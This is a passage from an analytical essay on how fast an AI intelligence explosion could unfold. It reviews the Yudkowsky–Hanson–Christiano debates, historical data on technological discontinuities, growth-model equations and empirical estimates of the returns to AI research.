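Yudkowsky replies that the same reasoning would show that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees. The cleverest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, but we couldn't have inferred from that whether a human could reach the Moon. Humans all have nearly the same brain, so the differences between them are weak evidence of what a very different mind could do. He also accepts that any mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but points out that "some" could mean three days rather than thirty years.

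I think most readers would find Yudkowsky more convincing here, at least against the claim that an explosion is impossible. Chollet's second argument is harder to dismiss. He says feedback loops are common but rarely explode, because other parts of the system become bottlenecks. For example, physics didn't advance faster between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950, even though physicists had much better tools.

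Yudkowsky points to the world economy, which has grown exponentially despite bottlenecks. This refutes the claim that feedback loops can't produce exponential growth, but an economy that takes decades to double is growing too slowly to count as an explosion. He broadly agrees that recent science has progressed at a steady pace. He blames human bureaucracies for this, without offering evidence, and doesn't expect them to hold back a single unified AI.

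His guesses allow for a lot of friction. If AI researchers thought a thousand times faster, he says, progress might speed up only fiftyfold. If they instead had computers a thousand times faster, it would probably speed up at most fivefold. Even a fiftyfold speedup would fit a decade of progress into about ten weeks. The two sides now disagree about how large the friction is, which people can measure.

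### Weaker versions come first

Christiano's main argument for a gradual takeoff, in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, is based on how technology develops and doesn't depend on evolution. A slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build than the machine itself, so it usually comes first. A slightly worse version of an AI that could transform the world would still be extremely useful. The most powerful AI should therefore arrive in a world that weaker AI has already changed a great deal.

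Yudkowsky mostly disputes the second step. He argues that an early design can contain nearly all the right ideas and still have almost no effect. He says nobody released a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions, and the Wright brothers didn't improve on an aeroplane that flew slightly less well. He adds that regulation could keep weaker AI out of much of the economy, so economic growth might give little warning of a fast takeoff.

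So far, AI has looked more like Christiano's picture. People found weak coding assistants useful before strong ones existed, as you would expect if the feedback loop strengthens gradually. This doesn't rule out a sharp change later, but as Alexander says, someone who predicts a sudden jump after a long period of gradual progress needs specific evidence for it.

Even a gradual takeoff could be quick, though. The world economy now doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3% a year. The four-year doubling in Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff would mean growth of 19% a year. He also gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes another "gradual" model, in which AI goes from doing 20% of human jobs to doing all of them in about three years. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year, and that final year alone could count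 as a fast takeoff.

### How often technology jumps

The research group AI Impacts tried to count sudden and gradual inventions instead of just citing examples. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the size of ships to the temperatures at which materials superconduct.

AI Impacts measured each jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later a new machine reaches 800. That is a hundred years of progress in five, so the machine arrived 95 years early. AI Impacts counted jumps of at least ten years as substantial and jumps of at least a hundred as large. It called a jump "robust" if it judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to count as a break from it.

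The group found 88 substantial jumps, 39 of them large. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) traces the large and robust ones to ten events. Nuclear weapons, the most famous of these, produced roughly 7,000 years' worth of progress in the energy released per kilogram of explosive, although they didn't clearly make explosives more cost-effective. The first transatlantic telegraph cable produced more than 2,000 years' worth of progress in the speed of sending a message across the ocean.

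Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large and robust jump. That figure is too high for technology in general, because the researchers went looking for jumps. AI Impacts (2019) describes its selection as probably "heavily skewed" towards them. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate count of 50 technologies, found 12 with big jumps. Its author guessed that about four of the 50, or 8%, would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, and suspected that even this was too high.

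One detail in the data supports Christiano's view. Most of the jumps were in particular features of a product, such as the height of a building, and 11 of the 16 trends in such features had a large jump. AI Impacts also had six trends that came closer to measuring how well a product did its job, such as how much cotton one worker could clean in a day, and none of them had a large jump. Six trends are too few to prove much, but this is the pattern you would expect if people make steady progress on whatever they are trying hardest to improve.

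The study gives only limited reassurance about AI, because it measures jumps in years of progress and AI improves a great deal in a few years. A model that arrived five years ahead of the trend would astonish people but fall below the ten-year threshold. AI Impacts found no jump above the threshold from AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom, but a jump below the threshold could still be a very large change in practice.

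An intelligence explosion would also change the pace of progress, and it doesn't require a single leap. The same study contains several such changes. The air speed record rose by 16 miles per hour a year until 1956 and by 129 a year afterwards. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a discovery in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. A speedup of that size in AI would fit roughly a decade of progress into a year. However, these were narrow records, and a speedup in one doesn't mean a whole field of research can speed up as much.

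### Chess and Go

Between 1984 and 2018, chess programs went from beatable to far better than any human, but they improved gradually. AI Impacts found no jump in the best program's rating during that period equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate.

Go programs improved much more abruptly. Their progress had stalled until Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016. In 2017 its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from the rules alone, played against itself for three days, and became far stronger than any human. Yudkowsky took this as striking confirmation of his view, because centuries of human knowledge about Go had turned out to be unnecessary.

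Christiano's explanation is that few people had worked seriously on Go, so a well-funded team could make many improvements at once. He expected fewer surprises of this kind as investment in AI grew. That seems plausible, and companies now invest in AI on the scale he had in mind. Sudden progress in a neglected area of AI isn't good evidence that progress will be sudden in areas where many companies compete.

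Go is also unusually easy to practise. A computer can play millions of games quickly and knows for certain who won each one. An AI that is learning to do research has to wait for experiments, and may not know for months whether an idea was good. DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a video game with hidden information, began by learning from human games. The three days also count only AlphaGo Zero's training, which came after people had spent years designing the system. AlphaGo Zero does show that human ability is not a natural stopping point, and that a system can pass it in days when feedback is fast and reliable. The parts of AI research that have quick automatic tests, such as making code run faster, are more like Go than the rest.

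### Whose predictions held up

Fifteen years after the debate, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* identified predictions in the book that events had begun to test. The table lists the main ones.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | So far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is hand-entered knowledge, as in Cyc, a promising route? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky was right |
| Which comes first, AI or brain emulation? | AI | Emulation, by a small margin | Yudkowsky was right |
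| How much does computing power matter? | Far less than algorithms | A great deal | Hanson was closer |
| Will improvements spread between AI projects? | Rarely | Yes | Hanson was closer |
| Does AI need the knowledge people have built up? | Not much | Yes | Yudkowsky for Go, Hanson for language models |
| Does progress come from a few deep insights? | Yes | No, from many small ones | People still disagree |

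The review gives Hanson a slight lead. Yudkowsky's worst error was about computing power. He had estimated that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, but developers have made progress by training on ever larger amounts of hardware. This is strong evidence against a lone AI in a basement improving itself overnight, but weaker evidence against a takeoff of several months in a company that already owns huge data centres.

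Commenters on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* thought the review was too kind to Hanson. One pointed out that he admired Cyc and believed AI would need a great deal of separately built knowledge. Someone who held that view in 2008 should have been astonished when one fairly simple kind of network learned to write essays and computer code from raw text. Yudkowsky has claimed credit for expecting this, but the reviewer couldn't find a clear prediction of it in the book. Commenters also disputed the review's verdict on sharing. Methods do spread quickly between companies, as Hanson expected, but developers still mostly train new models from scratch instead of transferring what an old one has learned.

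Yudkowsky and Christiano later took months to find a prediction they disagreed about, because both expected fairly steady progress until shortly before the end. They settled on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least a 16% chance, and Christiano at first gave it less than 4%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Yudkowsky had given this result about four times the probability Christiano had, so it is evidence for trusting him over Christiano by that factor. But it mainly shows that AI got good at mathematics sooner than Christiano expected, which could happen through fast, continuous progress without a jump.

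## When does AI improving AI speed up, and when does it slow down?

Measuring the friction in AI research is only useful if you know how much friction would stop an acceleration. Part of the answer, as noted earlier, is that a feedback loop speeds up if each doubling of AI's research ability takes less than twice the work of the one before. Computer scientists and economists have expressed this rule in equations that also account for the number of researchers working at once and the time each round of improvement takes.

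### Solomonoff's speed-up

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, built one of the earliest of these models. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a simplified version. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that AI researchers running on those computers take over the work of improving them. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on:

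2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After four years, the speed is infinite. After three years the computers are only four times as fast as at the start, and they pass a thousand times their starting speed about a day and a half before the four years are up.

Solomonoff's own version has two equations:

d*c*/d*t* = *R* × *x*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *a* × *c*

Here *c* is the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines, and it starts at 1. *R* is yearly spending on AI machines, and *x* is the computing power each dollar buys. In the first equation, spending adds researchers, who in the second make computing cheaper at a percentage rate proportional to their number. Solomonoff set the constant *a* so that the human community alone would halve the cost of computing every four years.

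The community again becomes infinite, at a date that depends on spending. Solomonoff guessed that by about 2025, $100 million would buy ten thousand machines with the computing power of a human brain, roughly matching the human community. Reaching the infinite point would then take about 11 years at $10 million a year, under five years at $100 million a year, and about 21 years at $1 million a year.

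In the 11-year case, the equations imply that the community takes almost ten years to grow tenfold, then only about one more year to grow tenfold again. So a decade of fairly unremarkable progress would end in something like a fast takeoff. Solomonoff compared the effect of a community a hundred times larger to relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers all arriving in one year. He took the infinity in the equations as a sign that they stop being valid as they approach it.

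The weakest assumption in both versions is that every doubling takes the same amount of research. Improving chips has in fact taken more and more researchers. Ord adds that it has taken more and more money, that new chips take time to manufacture, and that physics limits how far they can improve.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec tested whether the result holds under less generous assumptions. He supposed that computers produce knowledge at a rate proportional to their total power, and varied how much that knowledge increases their power. If each discovery multiplies computing power, growth becomes infinite, as Solomonoff found. Growth also becomes infinite if power rises only with the square of knowledge, which could happen if doubling knowledge doubled both the power of each computer and the number of computers. If power rises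 in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time.

Moravec's follow-up, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), shows that a prediction of infinite growth tells us little about speed. If something grows at a rate equal to its own size squared, it becomes infinite after one unit of time. With a power of 1.1 instead of 2, it takes ten units, and with a power of 1.01, it takes a hundred. A model that predicts a singularity could therefore describe either an explosion or centuries of barely noticeable acceleration.

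### Researchers against difficulty

Most recent models of AI progress adapt an equation from *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995). Earlier growth models implied that an economy with more researchers would grow at a faster percentage rate, but Jones argued that data from industrialised countries didn't fit this prediction.

To see how the equation works, let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the amount of research effort. The simplest assumption is that each researcher improves the software by a fixed percentage per year:

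d*A*/d*t* = *A* × *E*

This needs two corrections. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work and have to coordinate, so twice as many may not achieve twice as much. Replacing *E* with *E*^λ allows for this. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling it increases progress by only 41%.

The other correction is for ideas getting harder to find. Each time the software doubles in quality, the same team's percentage growth rate falls by a factor of 2^β. If β is 1, for example, it halves. With both corrections, the equation becomes:

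d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

It is easier to interpret after dividing both sides by *A*, which gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β

More research effort raises the growth rate of software quality, and the difficulty of improving already good software lowers it. Growth slows down unless research effort keeps rising. If effort grows by 10% a year, software quality eventually grows by 10% times λ/β a year. The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research effort (*r*), is the number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

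In Jones's model, long-run growth therefore depends on how fast the population grows, because people do the research. AI that can do all the research changes this, because better software then supplies more researchers. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling software quality doubles research effort, so *E* is proportional to *A*. The growth rate in the last equation is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β).

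If λ is greater than β, meaning *r* is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. If *r* is exactly 1, the extra researchers just keep up with the extra difficulty, and each doubling takes as long as the last. If *r* is less than 1, difficulty grows faster than the workforce, so the software keeps improving but each doubling takes longer.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives examples in which the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The table extends these examples to a thousandfold improvement, with λ set to 1 because duplicated work is left out.

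| *r* | Length of successive doublings | Time to improve 32-fold | Time to improve a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 days and so on | About 10 months | About 4.4 years |
| 1 | 30 days each | 5 months | 10 months |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 days and so on | Under 2.5 months | Under 3 months |

A fast takeoff doesn't require *r* to be above 1. If *r* is 1, software still improves a thousandfold in ten months because the process starts out fast. Even at 0.7, software improves about thirtyfold in the first year. That is no faster than Forethought's very rough figure for recent progress, about 64-fold a year including growth in hardware. But these gains would begin with AI that could already do everything AI researchers do, so they might matter much more.

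An *r* above 1 also doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, so *r* is 1.5, and the first doubling takes six months. Each doubling then takes 87% as long as the one before, and a thousandfold improvement takes almost three years. If λ and β are both halved, *r* is still 1.5, but the same improvement takes nearly four years. Progress speeds up whenever *r* is above 1, but how sharply it speeds up depends on the difference between λ and β.

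### When machines do all the research

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) applies the same kind of equation to an economy in which machines replace every researcher. It distinguishes two types of explosion. In a Type I explosion, growth rates rise without limit but output is finite at any given time. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite by a particular date.

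They find that fully automating research can produce Type II. Better ideas make the economy richer, a richer economy can buy more machines, and the machines find more ideas. Models of a software explosion hold hardware fixed, so they leave out the purchase of extra machines. Their conclusions are therefore more conservative than those of a model of the whole economy, and more relevant to what could happen within a year.

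Aghion and colleagues also explain why automation might not prevent growth from slowing. Research gets harder partly because scientists have more to learn before they can contribute anything new. AI might escape this problem, since it can absorb far more of what people already know. But it would still face the problem Thorstad raises, that easy discoveries run out. If they run out quickly enough, growth slows even with no humans involved.

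Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, similarly argue against Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. They define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour or computing power. Even full automation won't produce it if returns diminish too steeply or a bottleneck weakens the loop of AI improving AI. They tentatively conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough, but is getting stronger.

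Their model also drops the assumption that software twice as good provides twice as much research effort. Suppose a 10% improvement in algorithms adds only about 5% to research effort, perhaps because the improvement helps with tasks that have little to do with research. Progress would then accelerate only if *r* were above 2, instead of 1.

The original assumption is most plausible when software progress reduces the computing power needed to run AI. If a model of the same ability needs half the computing power, a company can run twice as many copies. Often, though, progress lets a company train a more capable model on the same computers, which gives it better researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues admit that treating this gain as proportional too is questionable. The assumption could also be too pessimistic, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not be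 able to replace one genius.

Forethought avoids the problem by counting an improvement in ability as a doubling if it increases the AI's research output as much as running twice as many copies would. This unit is sensible for the theory but hard to measure. Most available data instead track the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard.

### How many researchers automation would add

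Besides a value for *r*, the equations need a starting speed, which depends largely on how much research effort AI provides when it takes over the research. For OpenAI, Chan and colleagues estimated this effort, in the work described earlier, as equivalent to about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Frontier AI companies now employ thousands.

If a company went from 2,000 researchers to the equivalent of 20 million, a ten-thousandfold increase, progress would speed up by much less than that, because the researchers would duplicate a lot of work. If λ is 0.5, progress would be 100 times faster. With the low estimate of 2 million researchers it would be about 32 times faster, and with the high estimate of 200 million about 316 times. A tenfold error in the size of the workforce therefore changes the speedup only about threefold. These figures assume that the company takes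 all its computing power away from customers and that the new researchers have enough computing power for their experiments.

The most doubtful assumption is that expert-level AI will cost about as much to run as current systems. Current models often do better when they think for longer, so the first AI able to do all of a researcher's work may need to think for a very long time. Forethought considers a case in which AI needs thousands of seconds of thinking to do what a human expert does in one second. Ten million AI systems would then do only as much work as a few thousand people, so AI would hardly speed up research at first, even after taking it over.

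In that case, I. J. Good's machine would fall short of expectations, but perhaps only briefly. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Cheaper hardware accounts for some of this drop, and better software for a large part. They calculate that even at the present pace, efficiency gains would multiply an automated workforce by a hundred within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

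The initial increase could therefore be enough for a fast takeoff without further acceleration, since even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress each year. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) likewise counts very fast progress as an intelligence explosion even if it doesn't keep accelerating. Showing that *r* is slightly below 1 doesn't rule out a fast takeoff. A skeptic would also have to show that the initial speed-up is small, or that progress slows down soon after it.

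### How long each round takes

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each small gain immediately sped up the search for the next. In practice, a company has to finish and deploy an improved system before using it. Ord calls the length of one round of improvement the generation time, and shows that it strongly affects what the equations predict.

Suppose each generation takes six months, and the gain in each round is the square of the AI's current ability:

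*A*(*n*+1) = *A*(*n*) + *A*(*n*)²

If ability starts at 2, it rises to 6 after six months, 42 after a year, 1,806 after eighteen months and about 3.3 million after two years. This is far faster than exponential growth, because each six-month round multiplies ability by more than the one before. But ability never becomes infinite, because only a limited number of rounds fit into any period and each adds a finite amount.

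In the continuous version of the same rule, by contrast, ability becomes infinite after three months, before the first new generation is ready.

To reach infinity by some date, the AI has to complete infinitely many rounds before then, so the time each round takes must shrink towards zero fast enough. Suppose the first round takes six months, the second takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long, and so on. The rounds then shorten too slowly, and the total time grows without limit. If the second round instead takes a quarter as long as the first, the third a ninth and the fourth a sixteenth, and so on, infinitely many rounds fit into just under ten months.

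Ord proves that an AI's ability reaches infinity in finite time if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. When the total time is finite, adding just 1 to the AI's ability in each generation is enough, but otherwise no gain per generation is large enough.

In practice, generation time almost certainly can't shrink to nothing, given how long it takes to train models and make chips. An AI can also improve a model's performance by rewriting the software around it, such as the code that gives it tools and instructions, which can take seconds. But Ord expects these gains to run out quickly if the model itself doesn't improve.

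Ord therefore thinks an intelligence explosion might go through several phases. At first, human researchers improve AI at a roughly constant percentage rate. As AI takes over their work, rounds of improvement get shorter and growth speeds up. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles at a much faster exponential rate, assuming each round still brings the same percentage gain. For example, if each round doubled software quality and the shortest possible round were a month, growth would settle at about 4,000-fold a year. Finally, AI approaches some limit and progress levels off.

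This is a good argument against taking the infinities in earlier models literally, but Ord doubts that anyone in the field does. It is a weaker argument against a fast takeoff. In the example with six-month rounds, ability grows 21-fold in the first year and about 300-fold between months 6 and 18. The length of a round seriously hinders a takeoff within a year only if each round brings a fairly small gain.

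### What measurements could show

Ord also shows that nobody can tell from a few observations whether growth will become infinite. Suppose a company's AI improves by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, ability grows about 310-fold in the first year but always stays finite, even though many economic models would imply that such accelerating growth becomes infinite at some date.

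Whether a takeoff is fast depends on how much AI improves within a year. Whether growth would eventually become infinite is a separate question, which depends on how the feedback loop behaves at every level of ability, including levels no one will ever observe. A thousandfold improvement takes only ten doublings. If *r* stayed above 1 through those doublings, and the early ones were quick, the eventual fall in *r* as software approaches physical limits wouldn't matter much.

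The choice of measure can also mislead. One popular measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. Ord compares it to the average time a machine runs before it fails. That average becomes infinite even if the machine has only gone from failing occasionally to never failing. An AI could similarly reach an infinite time horizon on routine computer work and still lack the creativity to do original research. A sharp rise in the time horizon is therefore weaker evidence of an intelligence explosion than it looks.

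The hardest practical problem is estimating *r* precisely enough, because small differences have large effects near the break-even point. If λ is 1, each doubling takes about 8% longer than the last when *r* is 0.9, and about 6% less time when *r* is 1.1. After ten doublings, progress has slowed to less than half its original speed in the first case and is almost twice as fast as it was in the second. Existing estimates of *r* range from well below 1 to well above it.

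## Do research gains outrun the growing difficulty of AI research?

In most of the fields economists have measured, research gains do not outrun the growing difficulty of research. The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two other economists, which compares how fast technologies improved with how much research went into them. In field after field, steady progress needed more and more research. Thorstad's eighteenfold figure for semiconductors comes from this study.

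*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) describes a quick way to estimate r, the returns to research effort, by dividing the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of the research. Bloom's results give an r of about a third for the American economy as a whole, which means each doubling of productivity takes about eight times as much research as the one before. At the break-even point, an r of 1, each doubling takes twice as much. A technology with an r of a third would therefore slow down even if it did all its own research. The r for farming is also well below 1.

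The result for chips is very different. Research rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings, while chips doubled about 21 times, so r was about 5. With an r that high, progress would have sped up if better chips had automatically supplied more chip designers, as better AI could supply more AI researchers. Research got harder in both farming and chips, so predicting whether AI progress will speed up requires knowing which of the two AI research resembles, not just that it is getting harder.

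The figure of 5 is probably too high for this purpose. As Chan and colleagues point out, Bloom's study measured research by spending, which pays for equipment as well as people. If only the number of researchers grew, r would be lower. It is also hard to work out which research to count in AI, a problem that made Bloom and colleagues leave out many fields. They wanted to include the falling price of light, for example, but generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to it.

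### How fast does AI software improve?

Katja Grace made an early attempt to answer this question in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), which covered logic problems, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, scheduling and similar problems, and machine learning. Where the data were good, better algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and hardware seemed to account for around half of that. Grace established that software progress was large enough to matter, but her results can't be used to estimate r because she didn't measure how much research produced these gains.

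Researchers now usually measure software progress by the fall in computing power needed to train a model to a given standard. If that takes 100 units one year and 25 the next, the software has become four times as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing power needed to train a model to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell about 700-fold by 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year.

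The standard estimate for newer models is somewhat higher. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed about 230 models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* and found that software for pretraining became about three times as efficient each year. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold gains a year for the whole process, including the later training that teaches a model to reason or follow instructions.

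The tenfold figure is Anson Ho's best guess in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Ho gives an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold, and admits the guess might change from day to day.

That range is so wide because both ways of making the estimate are shaky. One is to measure how the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls over time. With few models to compare, this can give absurd answers. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the training compute. If that happened every month, software would improve more than 200-million-fold in a year. The other way is to fit a statistical model to many systems at once. Ho did this assuming that every company's software was equally good at any given time,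 which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, argued that correcting for this might cut the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

Reductions in training compute are also an imperfect measure of the progress a takeoff requires. *GATE* (2025), which presents an economic model of AI automation, warns that software may improve faster at reproducing existing abilities with less compute than at reaching new ones. DistilBERT, a small language model, kept 97% of the ability of the older model BERT with about 3% of the training compute. But it did so by learning from BERT, and this method only works when a better model already exists.

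### Estimates of r for software

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated r for American productivity, computer chess and several other kinds of software. Chess has unusually good records because developers updated Stockfish, a free chess program, constantly between 2013 and 2024, and anyone can test how much computing power each version needs to match an earlier one. Progress was mostly gradual, with one jump in 2020 when the developers added a neural network. The central estimate of r was below 1 for Stockfish and above 1 for computer vision.

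Their warning about the data matters more than either figure. In many cases they couldn't statistically rule out that λ was zero, which would mean that research effort has no effect on progress. Nobody believes this, but when effort and software quality both grow smoothly, a simple trend that ignores effort fits the data about as well as a model that includes it. Data too weak to show that effort matters are unlikely to give a precise value of r.

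In March 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought used estimates of this kind to argue that returns to AI research could be high enough for an explosion. They pointed out that the usual figure for software progress, threefold a year, was probably too low, and faster progress from the same research means a higher r. Their argument isn't independent confirmation. Davidson and Houlden (2025) say in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that both Forethought papers draw heavily on figures that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024.

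The most detailed estimates for AI come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which covers computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They used existing estimates of software progress in each field to measure research output, and the number of published papers to measure research effort, though Chan and colleagues describe the effort measure as the number of distinct authors. Their central values for r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, so its lower end is just above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields run from 0.73 to 2.09 and from 0.38 to 2.71.

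Taken at face value, these results slightly favour acceleration. The agreement between this study and the 2024 one is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ho worked on both and their methods are similar.

Ho and Whitfill also estimated r using OpenAI's computing and staff instead of counts of papers. They estimate that its computing for research and training grew about 3.7-fold a year between 2022 and 2025, and its staff about 2.3-fold. Weighting computing at two-thirds, roughly its share of the spending, they find that research inputs as a whole grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software improved about threefold a year. Dividing the logarithm of software growth by the logarithm of input growth gives an r of about 0.95. Cunningham and colleagues get almost exactly 1 from a similar calculation, in which software and inputs both triple each year.

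An r of about 1 is weaker evidence for a fast takeoff than it seems, because these two calculations count computing power as part of research effort. Ho and Whitfill think the effective r might be only a third as high if AI supplied more researchers but no more experimental compute.

### From r to a timetable

Chan and colleagues used the paper-count estimates to calculate how quickly progress would accelerate after AI had taken over all AI research. Averaging across the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. The rest follows from the growth equation:

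1. The growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ−β), or *A*^0.39. Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, which is about 1.31.
2. So each doubling takes 1 ÷ 1.31, or about 76%, as long as the one before.
3. For progress to become ten times faster, software must double log₂(10) ÷ 0.39 times, or about 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine.
4. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, about the present pace, nine doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) months, or about 17 months.

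At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

Most of the acceleration comes late. On these numbers, feedback alone would roughly double software progress in the first 12 months, from about sixfold at today's pace to about 13-fold. In the next five months, software would improve nearly 40-fold, which is much more like an explosion. The equation reaches infinity less than two months later, so it deserves little trust beyond month 17.

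The calculation is cautious in one respect, because it starts at today's speed and leaves out any immediate boost from adding millions of AI researchers at once. With that boost, the same feedback could easily happen within a year.

But the value of λ is suspicious, because 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. Duplicated work should keep the gain below twofold, and Erdil and colleagues cite a review of earlier studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns of this kind. Smooth historical data give a much better estimate of the ratio of λ to β than of either number alone, but the timetable depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ were 0.7 and r stayed the same, each doubling would take about 87% as long as the last, and progress would take about 32 months to become ten times faster.

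The length of the first doubling matters too. Doubling every 4.5 months is a little over sixfold growth a year. At threefold a year, the first doubling would take about 7.6 months and the tenfold speed-up about 29. At tenfold a year, the tenfold speed-up would take about 14 months. Halving either λ or the present rate of progress therefore lengthens the process from a year and a half to about two and a half years, even though r is above 1 in every case.

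### Progress that depends on scale

Software and computing power have so far grown together, which makes it easy to credit researchers with gains that came from bigger computers. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to separate the two by training small language models with and without particular inventions and measuring how much computing power each invention saved. They wanted to account for an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

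Most of the individual changes tested, such as new ways to normalise the signals inside a network, gave surprisingly small efficiency gains of less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an older design, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient.

The big exception was the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a fairly easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, and they estimate it was about 77-fold at the scale people used in 2017.

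They then extended these trends to the far larger training runs of 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The switch from LSTMs to transformers and a better division of computing power between model size and training data together made up 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had earlier attributed only about a fifth of all algorithmic gains to the transformer.

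Estimates of r can be too high because some algorithms help more as models get larger. Suppose researchers invent the transformer and then stop working, while their company keeps buying computers. Each year's model is larger, so its advantage over an LSTM of the same size grows, and the standard measure shows rapid software progress even though nobody is doing research. The usual method wrongly credits those gains to research. In a takeoff driven by software alone, the supply of computers would stop growing, and so this kind of progress would stop too. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme version, in which better algorithms are useless until someone has enough training compute to exploit them. Automated researchers could then invent much better algorithms but have to wait years for the hardware to use them.

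That is probably the best argument against the high estimates of r, but the evidence for it has gaps. The largest experiments used around 10¹⁸ calculations, but the conclusions are about models trained with about 10²³, so they depend on a trend holding over a hundred-thousandfold increase in scale. The experiments also didn't test improvements in data or in the later stages of training. Ho points out that models improved a lot in the year before February 2026 even though training runs hardly grew, which scale-dependent inventions can't easily explain.

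Researchers may also have found inventions that need scale because those were the ones worth looking for. Cunningham and colleagues note that companies expected more computing power every year, so they had little reason to look for methods suited to a fixed supply. If the supply stopped growing, AI researchers might look for such methods and find them. Ho is doubtful, arguing that people would probably have found them already if they were easy to find. But human researchers have had only a few years to look, and an automated workforce could search much harder.

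Ho thinks better data may explain more of recent progress than better algorithms do. This could help a takeoff if AI gets very good at producing its own training tasks, because progress could then continue without larger training runs. But it could hinder a takeoff if the gains came from buying human expertise and cleaning up text from the internet, since automated researchers couldn't easily repeat either.

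### Miscounted researchers and missing progress

Other errors make the estimate of r too low. Counting a field's papers is a poor way to measure effort because the field also benefits from work published elsewhere. For example, transformers use "residual connections", which let information skip past layers of a network, and that idea owes a lot to computer vision. Counting only papers on language misses the effort behind it. If neighbouring fields grew more slowly than language research, as they may well have, total effort grew more slowly than the number of language papers, and the true r is higher than the estimate. Measuring effort by OpenAI's own staff and computers has the same problem, because OpenAI also borrows ideas from universities, where research has probably grown more slowly.

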